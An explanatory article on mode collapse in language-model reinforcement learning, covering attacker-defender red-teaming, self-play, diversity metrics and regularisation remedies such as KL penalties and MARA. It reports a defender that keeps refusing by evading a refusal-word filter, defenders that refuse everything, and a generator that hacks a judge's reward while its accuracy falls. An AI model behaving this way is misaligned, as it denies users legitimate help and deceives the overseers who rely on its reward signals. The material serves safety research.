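# Keeping outputs diverse when language models are trained against each other: mode collapse, regularisation and reward-model refinement

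## What mode collapse is and how language models are trained against each other

Mode collapse occurs when a generative model's outputs concentrate on a few kinds, although other good kinds exist. The term comes from work on generative adversarial networks, a method from 2014 in which one neural network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. If the first network learns to draw a convincing 7, it may keep drawing 7s and never draw the other nine digits. Language models develop the same fault under reinforcement learning, including when two models are trained against each other, for example with one attacking and the other defending, or one setting problems and the other solving them.

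A mode here is a group of outputs that are alike in what matters for the task. Wording alone seldom shows whether two outputs belong to the same mode. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two mathematics problems, one about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels. The same procedure solves both, so they are one mode for a model that is learning to solve problems. Concentrating on one answer is not always mode collapse. A model that always answers "12" to "what is 7 + 5?" has lost nothing, because there is no other good answer.

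### Reinforcement learning in outline

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and so to every whole response to a prompt. The *policy* is the model in training, seen as this probability distribution over responses. One round of reinforcement learning changes it as follows:

1. Sample several responses to a prompt from the policy.
2. Score each response. The score is the reward.
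3. Subtract the average score from each score.
4. Adjust the model's weights so that responses above the average become more probable and responses below it less probable.

Suppose the policy gives eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Subtracting it from each score gives each right answer a push of +0.75 and each wrong one a push of −0.25. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Some other algorithms train a second network to predict the expected score instead of averaging a group's scores.

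If all eight answers score the same, every difference is zero and the policy learns nothing from that round. The reward also doesn't measure variety, so two right answers get the same reward whether they use the same method or different ones. Developers often limit how far the policy moves with a *KL penalty*, a deduction that grows as the policy moves away from a *reference model*. The reference model is a fixed copy of the model, usually from the start of training.

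The score can come from a verifier, a reward model or a judge. A *verifier* is a program that checks an output against a known answer or rule. A *reward model* is a model trained to score outputs, often from examples that people have labelled or ranked. A *judge* is a language model prompted to give a verdict, which becomes the reward. Verifiers make the fewest mistakes, but they need something to check against, and open-ended research and summaries of long documents have no answer key. For such work, developers depend on reward models and judges, whose errors a policy can learn to exploit.

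### Who gets paid for what

In the attacker and defender set-up, the attacker earns reward for prompts that make the defender misbehave, and the defender earns reward for handling those prompts well. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless seed prompt, and the defender replies. The defender gains points for a harmless reply and loses points for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses points for doing the reverse, so a defender that refuses everything loses points on harmless prompts. The attacker's game reward is the negative of the defender's, so the attacker can win with a dangerous request that the defender answers or an innocent request that looks dangerous and that the defender refuses.

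A task-setter earns reward for problems of the right difficulty, and a solver earns reward for solving them. R-Zero, an earlier method that Li and colleagues build on, has no answer key. The solver answers each question several times, and *s* is the share of its answers in the largest group of matching answers. The setter receives min(*s*, 1 − *s*), minus a penalty for repeating itself. If all ten answers agree, the question was too easy and the setter gets nothing; if five of the ten agree, it gets the maximum of 0.5. The solver then receives 1 for each answer that matches the most common one and 0 for each that doesn't, even when the most common answer is wrong.

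The generator and critic set-up rewards the generator for a convincing answer and the critic for exposing faults in it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a generator solves a mathematics problem and a critic argues against the solution. A weaker judge, which does not change during training, reads both and votes eight times on whether the generator's final answer is correct. The generator's reward is *r*, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − *r*, so six votes out of eight give the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In *MADA-RL* (2026), the critic reads the generators' answers and then gives its own, rather than arguing against them. Its score is its own reward minus twice the generators' average accuracy on that question, so a correct answer scores highest when the generators failed.

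An assistant trained with a simulated user is rewarded for doing what the user wanted. The simulated user, if developers train it, may be rewarded for behaving like a real person or for making requests that the assistant handles badly, and these two rewards produce very different games. In the remaining set-up, the generator's opponent is the reward model that scores it. The generator is rewarded for high scores, while the reward model is trained to tell the generator's outputs from better ones. The image networks for which the term "mode collapse" was coined were trained in a similar way.

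### Zero-sum games, equilibrium and self-play

A game is *zero-sum* if whatever one player gains the other loses. Liu and colleagues' game rewards have this form, though they add some side rewards, such as one for keeping to the required format. Kenton and colleagues' payoffs always add up to 1 rather than 0, which doesn't change how the players should play. In a *general-sum* game, the players' interests can overlap. R-Zero is a mixed case. The solver's average reward on a question is about *s*. While *s* is below one half, the setter's reward before the penalty is also *s*, so both players gain from more agreement among the answers. When *s* is above one half, the setter's reward before the penalty is 1 − *s*, so the setter loses what the solver gains.

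A *best response* is the strategy that scores highest against a particular strategy of the opponent. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither player can gain by changing only their own. Rock-paper-scissors has one equilibrium, in which both players choose each move a third of the time. Against someone who always plays rock, the best response is to play paper every time. If an attacker trained against an unchanging defender becomes monotonous, the training may still have worked, because against a fixed strategy one move always does at least as well as any mix of moves.

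Equilibrium appeals to safety researchers because of an argument by Liu and colleagues. Suppose the reward model scores each exchange between −1 and 1, the defender tries to raise the score, the attacker tries to lower it, and a plain refusal scores 0. The defender can always refuse and score 0, so at equilibrium it must score at least 0, or it would gain by switching to refusal. The attacker also cannot lower the equilibrium score by switching to another prompt. So no prompt brings the score below 0, and in that sense every response is safe.

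The argument is valid, but its guarantee is weaker than it might seem. "Safe" means only that the reward model scores a response as safe, and that score can be wrong. A defender that refuses everything also meets the bound. And the result holds only at the equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues concede may be hard to reach in practice.

They try to approach it through *self-play*, in which a model trains against itself or a copy that improves along with it. One model plays both attacker and defender under different instructions, and training in either role updates the same weights. Kenton and colleagues do the same with a generator and a critic, giving each role about half of every training batch. R-Zero starts its two players from one base model but then updates them in turn, keeping each fixed while the other trains. A *static opponent* never changes while the other player trains, and a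 *population* is a set of different models or saved checkpoints that take turns as opponents.

### Collapse onto two topics

An attacker trained against a static opponent can collapse into producing only a few kinds of prompt. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) sort such an attacker's prompts by type. Two modes account for more than three quarters of the prompts, with requests about stealing ("Tell me how to steal from...") making up 54.7% and requests about killing 23.1%.

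For this kind of training, the table's caption cites an older study, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which trained an attacker against a fixed chatbot built on DeepMind's Gopher model. That study gives a different example of collapse, so the two percentages probably come from a run that Ma and colleagues made with a similar method. Perez and colleagues used a classifier to score how offensive the chatbot's replies were, and they tried three strengths of a KL penalty meant to stop the attacker from settling on a single successful question. With the strongest penalty, 13.9% of the chatbot's replies were offensive, compared with 3.7% when the questions came from an untrained attacker. With the weakest, 42.3% were offensive, but 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

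Gopher dates from 2021 and Ma and colleagues worked with models of 3 billion parameters, so we shouldn't expect the same percentages from a current system. But the pattern has reappeared. In 2025, Liu and colleagues found that when an attacker was trained against a static defender, its prompts were scattered at first and later converged on a few dominant modes.

### How reward hacking differs

The classifier rated the question about invisibility as a good attack, and the chatbot did give offensive replies to it. The problem was that the attacker asked little else. *Reward hacking* is a different failure, in which the policy gains reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal, without doing the task better. Kenton and colleagues show it in a generator trained with a judge and no critic. The generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts agreed less and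 less with the true answers.

The two failures can occur separately or together. Ma and colleagues saw their defender settle on one well-rewarded habit, opening with "As an AI Language Model" and declining to answer. They tried to block this by filtering out any reply that contained words typical of refusals, but the defender found numerous other ways of refusing that the word list did not cover. Judged only by the variety of its wording, the defender had improved, but it was still evading the filter and refusing to answer.

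Ma and colleagues trace both failures to *Goodhart's law*, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". An attacker's success rate against one fixed defender is a fair measure of its skill until the attacker is trained to raise it. The attacker can then do so by repeating the one question that works (mode collapse) or by producing odd strings that the scorer wrongly counts as successes (reward hacking). They expect the problem to be less severe when the defender changes too, so their proposed solver trains each side against a population. That seems right for the part of the target that depends on the defender. But the reward model in their experiments stays fixed while the players learn, and changing the opponent does not correct its mistakes.

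### What a narrow player costs its opponent

A narrow range of outputs can be harmless when a model is not trained against another model. A user who wants one working proof does not mind if the model would have found the same proof every time. When two models are trained against each other, one model's outputs are the other's training data, so a narrow range of outputs limits what the other can learn.

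Of every 1,000 prompts sent by the attacker with two dominant topics, about 547 concern stealing and 231 killing, which leaves 222 for everything else, including fraud, self-harm, private data and weapons. A defender trained on these prompts gets plenty of practice at refusing requests about stealing and killing, but on other topics it has to rely on whatever carries over. Its failure rate against the attacker will fall, perhaps to nearly zero, but that rate will mainly measure its behaviour on two topics. Real attackers can choose others. As Perez and colleagues point out, an outsider needs only one attack that works, while the defence has to hold against all of them.

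Solvers suffer in a similar way. Li and colleagues report that models trained with R-Zero typically stop improving or get worse after about three rounds of alternating training, and they blame tasks that look varied but exercise the same few skills. (Wrong majority answers, which R-Zero also trains on, could contribute to the same decline.)

The damage can also affect the player that caused it. Ma and colleagues warn that collapse on one side may lead both sides into fixed, repetitive patterns, and the way scores are calculated in a training round suggests how this could happen. Suppose the defender has learned to give every prompt the same refusal, and the scorer checks only whether the reply was harmful. Then all the attacker's prompts get the same score, however good or bad the ideas in them, and subtracting the average reduces every score to zero, so the attacker has nothing to learn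 from.

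## Measuring how varied the outputs are

Developers usually watch the average reward during training, but it cannot show mode collapse. A policy that gives a hundred different answers scoring 0.9 each has the same average reward as a policy that gives one of those answers a hundred times. Plotting all the scores doesn't help, because the two plots would be identical. Accuracy, human ratings and any other measure that scores one output at a time have the same limitation.

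Quality can rise while variety falls. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from different stages of training. On story-writing prompts, a judge preferred the fully trained models' stories to those of the base model (the model before post-training) in more than 97% of comparisons, but the effective number of different stories in sixteen attempts fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) relays a similar case, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. This result is second-hand, so it is more an illustration than evidence.

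### The procedure

To detect collapse, developers have to compare outputs with each other:

1. Choose a set of prompts before training starts and keep them out of the training data.
2. Sample many outputs per prompt from the untrained policy, at a fixed *temperature* (a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens).
3. Sort the outputs into modes.
4. Compute a diversity figure for each prompt and average over prompts.
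5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with every checkpoint, changing nothing else.

In a game with several turns, the policy's outputs depend partly on the opponent's messages. The opponent therefore has to be the same frozen model at every measurement, or a change in the opponent will look like a change in the policy.

Karouzos and colleagues took 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) took 32 at each checkpoint, at a temperature of 1. Figures from different temperatures are not comparable, because temperature can change the diversity of outputs even when the model stays the same. When d'Aliberti and colleagues raised the temperature of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 0 to 2, with its reasoning switched off, the average number of different correct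 solutions in eight attempts rose from 0.67 to 1.15.

### Entropy, word overlap and embeddings

Some measures skip step 3 and work on the raw outputs. Of these, *token entropy* takes the least computation. The entropy of a probability distribution, H = −Σ *p* ln *p*, is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) connects mode collapse to a fall in the entropy of the policy over whole responses. There are too many possible responses to sum over, so developers average the entropy of the next-token distribution across positions instead.

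Average token entropy can badly misrepresent how many modes a policy has. For example, suppose two policies write 200-token responses. The first chooses between two solution methods with equal probability at the first token, and every later token is certain. It has two modes, and its average token entropy is ln 2 / 200, or about 0.003. The second has one mode because it always uses the same method, but it chooses between two synonyms with equal probability at fifty places, so its average token entropy is fifty times higher.

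Word-overlap measures have a similar weakness. *Distinct-n* is the number of different *n*-word sequences in a set of outputs, divided by the total number of such sequences. *Self-BLEU* scores each output by how many of its short word sequences also occur in the other outputs, so a high value means little variety. Longer texts get a lower distinct-n just because they repeat common phrases. Karouzos and colleagues used a corrected version, which divides by the number of different sequences expected by chance at that length. On the story prompts, the corrected score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in one of the trained models, which on its own would suggest that the stories had become far more varied, but a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

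The measure of variety in meaning was mean embedding distance, often called *SBERT* after the family of models that produce the embeddings. These models turn each text into a vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The measure is the average cosine distance over all pairs of outputs, which is 0 when all outputs are identical and near 1 when they are unrelated. Embeddings reflect subject matter more than method, so tasks on different subjects can score high even if they all need the same skill.

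The average distance between pairs also doesn't show how the outputs are grouped. Suppose sixteen outputs form two groups of eight, with distance 0 inside a group and 1 between groups. The mean distance is 0.53. Sixteen outputs that all lie 0.53 from each other have the same mean, though no two are alike. The *Vendi score* distinguishes the two cases. To compute it, put the similarities of all *K* outputs (here, 1 minus the distance) in a *K* × *K* matrix, divide every entry by *K*, find the eigenvalues λ, and take exp(−Σ λ ln λ). The score ranges from 1, when all outputs are identical, to *K*, when none resembles any other. It is 2 for the two groups and about 7.7 for the evenly spread set.

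The Vendi score still depends on the embedding. Karouzos and colleagues point out that any agreement between it and mean embedding distance is not independent confirmation, because both come from the same similarities.

### The effective number of modes

Once the outputs are in groups, the simplest measure of variety is the number of groups. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that a hundred requests for a shade of blue produced 40 different shades from the trained model, compared with 18 from the model before training. But this count ignores how many outputs are in each group. If 61 of the hundred answers were "azure" and 39 other shades appeared once each, the count would still be 40.

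The *effective number of modes* accounts for how common each mode is. It is exp(H), where H is the entropy of the modes' shares. This equals the number of equally common modes that would have the same entropy. For the azure example it is about 8.

Ma and colleagues' attacker devoted 54.7% of its prompts to stealing and 23.1% to killing, which leaves 22.2%. Treating that remainder as one mode gives

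H = 0.547 × ln(1/0.547) + 0.231 × ln(1/0.231) + 0.222 × ln(1/0.222) ≈ 0.330 + 0.339 + 0.334 ≈ 1.00,

and exp(1.00) is about 2.7. Now suppose the remainder consists of twenty equally common modes with 1.11% each. Together they contribute 0.222 × ln(1/0.0111), or about 1.00, in place of 0.334. H rises to 1.67 and the effective number to 5.3.

Both calculations use the same attacker prompts and differ only in how they group them. Splitting every mode into two equal halves would double the figure again. So "5.3 modes" means little without the grouping rule, and a comparison between checkpoints is valid only if the rule stays the same.

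A second effective number, 1/Σ *p*², used by d'Aliberti and colleagues, depends less on rare modes. For the same attacker, it is 2.5 with one remaining mode and 2.8 with twenty. This stability is useful for checking whether a few modes dominate, but exp(H) is better for checking whether rare kinds of attack are disappearing.

For some tasks a program can sort the outputs, but attack prompts and essays usually need a classifier or a judge. That adds a model call for every output and makes the figure depend on how that model separates outputs. It is sensible to check a sample by hand and to use the same version of the sorting model throughout.

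### Counting correct solutions

If a task has a verifier, we can use measures that count only correct outputs. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a single attempt is correct with probability *P*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*k*. *Distinct@k* is the expected number of different correct solutions among *k* attempts. If solution *c* makes up a share *q_c* of the correct outputs, distinct@k is the sum over all solutions of 1 − (1 − *P q_c*)^*k*.

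As d'Aliberti and colleagues stress, pass@k and distinct@k also rise with accuracy, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more diverse outputs. Consider a policy that is right 20% of the time and spreads its correct answers evenly over four solutions. After training, it is right 90% of the time, but 90% of its correct answers use one of those solutions and the rest use one other. Pass@8 rises from 0.83 to almost 1 and distinct@8 from 1.35 to 1.53, even though two of the four solutions have vanished and a third has become rare.

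They address this with *pairwise correct-mode diversity* (PCMD), the probability that two randomly chosen correct outputs use different solutions, or 1 − Σ *q_c*². In the example, PCMD falls from 0.75 to 0.18, equivalent to going from 4 effective modes to 1.2. However, PCMD is undefined for prompts with fewer than two correct outputs.

### A benchmark with verified modes

To apply this measure, d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a set of synthetic problems with several correct solutions each. Its verifier reports both whether an answer is correct and which solution it uses, so no judge has to decide what counts as different. There are five kinds of problem:

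- In graph colouring, the policy colours the points of a network so that no linked points match, and each valid colouring is a mode.
- In Countdown, it combines given numbers to reach a target. Reordering a sum does not create a new mode.
- In the Python tasks, it writes a function that returns a proper divisor of each input. Two functions are the same mode if they return the same divisors.
- In MathIR, it picks steps for solving an equation, and the mode is the sequence of equations along the way.
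- In PantryPlan, it chooses ingredients that meet nutritional limits, and the mode is the set of ingredients.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with three reinforcement-learning algorithms on each kind of problem. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way, but after training that number fell to as few as 22. A smaller, half-billion-parameter model lost about 99% of its PCMD on average. Raising the temperature did not restore the variety. On graph colouring, the smaller model's PCMD never rose above 0.021 at any setting up to 2.

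Seven large commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were also narrow, averaging between 1.17 and 1.47 effective modes. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured all 128 of the harder graphs correctly in all eight attempts, but 95.1% of the pairs of attempts gave the same colouring. On the hardest Python problems in this test, 512 attempts produced an average of 1.3 different solutions out of about 355. These measurements cannot show that reinforcement learning caused the narrowness, because they come from finished models. Prompt wording explains part of the narrowness. After d'Aliberti and colleagues removed solution hints from the MathIR problems, GPT-5.6 Sol found almost one more solution in eight correct attempts.

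The benchmark also shows that measured diversity can depend heavily on how answers are grouped. On the second difficulty level of the Python tasks, a training method designed to preserve solutions produced 0.43 more distinct solutions in eight attempts than ordinary training. When d'Aliberti and colleagues regrouped the answers so that a divisor and its counterpart (such as 3 and 6 for the number 18) counted as the same, the advantage shrank to 0.075, and at the next difficulty level it disappeared.

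They caution that more modes are not always better. A solution can pass the verifier and still be risky or expensive, and PCMD does not measure whether an extra solution is worth having. They tested one possible benefit by withdrawing an option, such as an ingredient, after the policy had answered. Policies trained to keep more solutions were generally more likely to have a valid answer left. But that training also changed the policies in other ways, so diversity may not account for the whole benefit.

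The evidence for collapse during training comes from small models that gave short answers and were trained without an opponent. The measure is probably safer to apply to adversarial training than the percentages are.

### Within a prompt, across prompts and over time

Someone who wants several ideas for one request needs variety *within* a prompt. An opponent model trains against the outputs for all prompts, so what it can learn also depends on variety *across* prompts. Computing one effective number on the pooled outputs for all prompts measures both kinds of variety together.

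Suppose an attacker rewrites ten seed prompts, always using the same trick for a given prompt but a different trick for each prompt. Its effective number is 1 within a prompt and 10 across prompts. Another attacker chooses between the same two tricks with equal probability on every seed, which gives 2 on both measures. The entropy of the pooled outputs equals the average entropy within a prompt plus a term for how strongly the choice of mode depends on the prompt, so the two measures together show which kind of variety a policy has lost. Karouzos and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback can reduce both at once. Pooling makes sense only for modes that mean the same thing under every prompt, which is true of attack strategies but not of colourings of different graphs.

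Variety *over time* is separate again. If an attacker uses only one trick at the first checkpoint, only another at the second and only a third at the last, each checkpoint has one mode and the pool of all three has three. Players that chase each other as in rock-paper-scissors can produce this pattern. The effective number stays at 1 throughout, so a log has to include the modes' names and shares to reveal it. (Whether today's defender still withstands the first trick is a question for attack-transfer tables, which pit saved attackers against saved defenders.)

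### What to log, and which alarms to ignore

A minimal log for each checkpoint could contain:

- the average reward, and the share of sampled groups in which the scores differ. In the Python tasks, only 1.5% of the smallest model's groups contained both right and wrong answers, so the other 98.5% taught it nothing;
- the number of different strings per prompt, which costs nothing and catches the worst cases. The same model began with 7.99 different strings in eight attempts and later gave one string eight times;
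- the effective number of modes among good outputs, within and across prompts, with the number of prompts behind it;
- the name and share of each large mode;
- token entropy and output length, as cheap early warnings;
- the raw outputs, the temperature and the grouping rule, so that someone can regroup later.

Diversity should be measured only among good outputs because a policy can raise its score by rambling or switching language. *Forty Shades of Blue* therefore gives credit for diversity only above a quality threshold. If a reward model or judge sets that threshold, the log should also include a measure of that model's errors.

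Measuring diversity only among correct outputs also guards against false alarms. Suppose a policy answers "what is 7 + 5?" with "12" 40% of the time and with six wrong numbers 10% of the time each. The effective number of answers is 5.7. If training teaches the policy to always answer "12", that number falls to 1 and entropy falls to zero, as they should. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the diversity loss remained when they looked only at correct outputs. It was 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another, where nearly all of the apparent collapse was the disappearance of wrong answers.

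PCMD can also give a false alarm because of how it is calculated. As a policy improves, it gets two correct answers on harder prompts, which then enter the PCMD average and can change it even if nothing has changed on the earlier prompts. Comparing two checkpoints only on prompts that qualify at both avoids this. A missing PCMD value also does not mean zero diversity. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, none of 4,096 final MathIR answers was correct, so PCMD was undefined. The problem was a loss of accuracy, which the reward curve would have shown.

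## How the training objective sets the spread of outputs

A policy can collapse even when the reward is entirely correct. Suppose a verifier gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. Plain reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, Σ *p*(*y*) *R*(*y*), where *p*(*y*) is the probability of response *y* and *R*(*y*) is its reward. If solutions A and B are both correct, a policy scores 1 whether it always gives A, always gives B or mixes the two. Every mixture is optimal, so the split between A and B depends on chance during training.

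### Chance and repetition

Suppose a group of eight answers contains four correct ones that use method A, two correct ones that use method B, and two wrong ones. Correct answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, so the average is 0.75 and each correct answer gets a push of +0.25. This adds up to +1.0 for A and +0.5 for B. A gets the larger total only because it came up more often, and the update will tend to make it more common still. Chance may favour B later, but nothing in the reward pushes the policy back towards an even split.

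*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that such accidents reduce variety on average. It proves this for a simplified case in which a policy trains repeatedly on its own samples and every sample earns a reward of 1. The average update is zero, but the expected entropy still falls, provided that entropy is a concave function of the weights over the range of each update. In an extreme example, a policy chooses between answers A and B, and each round resets their probabilities to their shares of its last eight samples. If it starts at 50:50, the probability that two of its outputs differ falls on average from 0.5 to 0.13 in ten rounds. Once all eight samples agree, the other answer never returns. The proof also covers the case where every sample earns −1, which is surprising because common outputs are then penalised most.

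A second process does not depend on chance. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) treats the policy as a direct choice between outcomes, with one adjustable number for each. Under gradient ascent, ln(*p*_A / *p*_B) then changes at the rate *p*_A *a*_A − *p*_B *a*_B, where *a* is an outcome's reward minus the average reward. If A has a probability of 60%, B 30% and wrong answers 10%, both correct answers have *a* = 0.1. The rate is therefore 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03, so A's lead grows because A was already more likely.

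Sinha and colleagues conclude that the ratio grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable. When the rewards are equal, the growth is slower than exponential, because *a* shrinks as the wrong answers disappear, which slows the drift. They also argue that entropy bonuses and KL penalties only delay the collapse, but a KL penalty changes the objective to one whose optimum gives both answers some probability.

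Their small grid experiment shows that an entropy bonus can fail to keep outputs diverse. Two destinations earned the same reward, but 35 routes led to the first and only 7 to the second. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both early in training, but by the end it went to the first nearly 100% of the time. Choosing evenly among the 42 routes would have led to the second 17% of the time. The same could happen with text when one solution can be worded in many more ways than another.

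### The optimum with a KL penalty

With a KL penalty of strength *b*, the objective becomes

Σ *p*(*y*) *R*(*y*) − *b* Σ *p*(*y*) ln(*p*(*y*) / *p*_ref(*y*)),

where *p*_ref is the reference model's probability. To find the optimum, take any two responses, 1 and 2. Moving a tiny amount of probability from one to the other must leave the objective unchanged, or the policy could still improve. This requires

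*R*(1) − *b* ln(*p*(1) / *p*_ref(1)) = *R*(2) − *b* ln(*p*(2) / *p*_ref(2)),

and rearranging gives

*p*(1) / *p*(2) = (*p*_ref(1) / *p*_ref(2)) × exp((*R*(1) − *R*(2)) / *b*).

Because this holds for every pair, the optimal probability of a response is proportional to *p*_ref(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*) / *b*). An entropy bonus of strength *b* gives the same formula with all reference probabilities equal.

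Suppose two modes are equally likely at the start and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, a difference that many users would not notice. If *b* is 0.1, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is exp(0.1/0.1), or 2.72, so they end with probabilities of 73% and 27%, and the effective number of modes drops from 2 to 1.8. If *b* is 0.02, the ratio is exp(5), or 148, so they end with 99.3% and 0.7%, and the effective number drops to 1.04.

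A stronger penalty keeps the modes' probabilities closer together, but it also leaves more probability on bad answers. At *b* = 1, the two modes end at 52.5% and 47.5%. A wrong answer with reward 0 that started out as likely as the best one would still be 37% as likely as the best one after training.

If both modes earn exactly 1 but the reference model chooses the first 90% of the time, the split stays at 90 to 10. The exponential factor in the ratio of their probabilities is 1 for any value of *b*, so changing the strength of the penalty doesn't make the rarer solution more likely.

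*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a generator against a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution. The paper uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. If the reference model gives every response some probability, the optimal policy does too, so it cannot put all its probability on a few responses. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can be too small to matter. At *b* = 0.001, the mode with reward 0.9 keeps a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so in practice it will never be sampled.

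### The case that collapse is built in

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (ICLR 2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) base their argument on this formula, asking what policy training would produce if it solved its problem perfectly. At the common penalty strength of 0.001, the best-scoring mode gets practically all the probability. If a verifier gives all correct answers the same reward, any imbalance between them in the reference model persists. More computing power, better data or a better optimiser would only bring the policy closer to the same narrow optimum.

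When a rare mode has a higher reward than a common one, *b* determines which is more likely after training. In one of the paper's simulations, the common mode had a reward of 0.75 and the rare one 1.0, with log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95 under the reference model. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely when *b* = (1 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05), or about 0.132. Consistent with this, the trained policy gave more probability to the common mode at *b* = 0.15 and to the rare one at *b* = 0.10.

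GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group, which can further strengthen the preference for higher-scoring answers. If half the answers in a group score 1.0 and half score 0.9, their normalised scores are 2 apart instead of 0.1.

The argument is convincing when rewards are unequal and the penalty is weak, but it explains less when rewards are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, rewarding both equally. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. The formula predicts that the starting ratio should survive, so it cannot by itself explain a complete collapse, especially onto 2. Chance and repetition probably explain the rest, and may also explain why d'Aliberti and colleagues saw variety fall among correct answers that a verifier could not distinguish by quality.

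### Paying more for rare good answers

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose is Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the rewards so that the optimum is even. It works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold above which a response counts as good.
2. Among the good responses in a batch, find the one that the reference model considers most probable. Call it the anchor, *z*.
3. Give each good response *y* the reward *R*(*z*) + *b* (ln *p*_ref(*z*) − ln *p*_ref(*y*)).
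4. Leave the other rewards alone and train as usual.

Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum cancels *p*_ref(*y*), so all good responses end up equally likely. If two equally good answers start with probabilities in a 90 to 10 ratio, the rarer one receives *b* ln 9 more reward, which is 0.22 when *b* is 0.1 and 0.002 when *b* is 0.001.

In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both almost equally often and earned as much reward as runs with ordinary training. The gains were less clear when GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat requests, using a reward model to score the answers. The average number of functionally different answers rose from 3.88 with the ordinary algorithm to 4.14 with MARA, and to 4.62 with MARA and a different form of KL. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the larger gain clearly exceeds the noise.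 Embedding diversity did not improve, but a second reward model, not used in training, also gave higher scores to the MARA answers.

Another test of MARA used drug design, where a model generates molecules as strings of text. On one task, the number of unique high-scoring molecules rose by 4%, from 6,569 to 6,834, but the number of structurally distinct groups fell from 67 to 59, a difference within the noise.

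Those results point to a limitation of MARA: it evens out probability across individual responses, and a mode can contain many responses. If solution A has a thousand good wordings and solution B has ten, an even spread over wordings gives A 99% of the probability. The bonus also grows as a response becomes less probable under the reference model, so odd or rambling text can earn extra reward if it passes the threshold. This may do little harm with a verifier, but it would be riskier with a reward model that sometimes passes bad text.

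### Forward instead of reverse KL

The penalty so far has been the *reverse* KL divergence, Σ *p* ln(*p* / *p*_ref), which averages over the policy's outputs. The *forward* KL divergence, Σ *p*_ref ln(*p*_ref / *p*), averages over the reference model's outputs instead, so it penalises a lost mode much more heavily. If the reference model splits its answers 90 to 10 between two modes and the policy drops the rarer one entirely, the reverse divergence is only ln(1/0.9), or 0.105, while the forward divergence is infinite.

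Textbooks describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering". GX-Chen and colleagues warn against applying these labels to language models. The labels fit cases where a model is too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible model can match both peaks with either divergence, so the shape of the target matters more than the choice of divergence.

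With a forward penalty, they show, the optimal probability is *b* *p*_ref(*y*) / (Λ − *R*(*y*)), where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Applying both formulas to the two modes with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 gives the following shares for the slightly worse mode:

| Penalty strength *b* | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
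| 0.1 | 26.9% | 29.3% |
| 0.02 | 0.7% | 9.0% |
| 0.001 | practically 0 | 0.5% |

Forward KL makes little difference under a strong penalty, but under a weak one it keeps the second mode common enough to sample, although a share of 0.5% is still close to collapse. When rewards are equal, forward KL also preserves the reference model's ratio, so a 90 to 10 split remains 90 to 10.

In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues make the most direct attempt to use forward KL for diversity. Before training, they sample several answers to each problem from the starting model and separate the problems it nearly always solves from the rest. On the harder problems, the policy trains for reward with no penalty. On the easier ones, it trains only to keep the forward KL small, using stored correct answers from the starting model. The total loss is the ordinary loss on the hard problems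 plus a weight η times the forward KL on the easy ones. They also offer a version that uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which averages the KL divergences from each distribution to the midpoint between them.

Li, Zhou and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and database queries with Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They report that it achieved higher pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO and produced several styles of solution where reverse KL produced one. Models trained with reverse KL or no KL penalty solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training.

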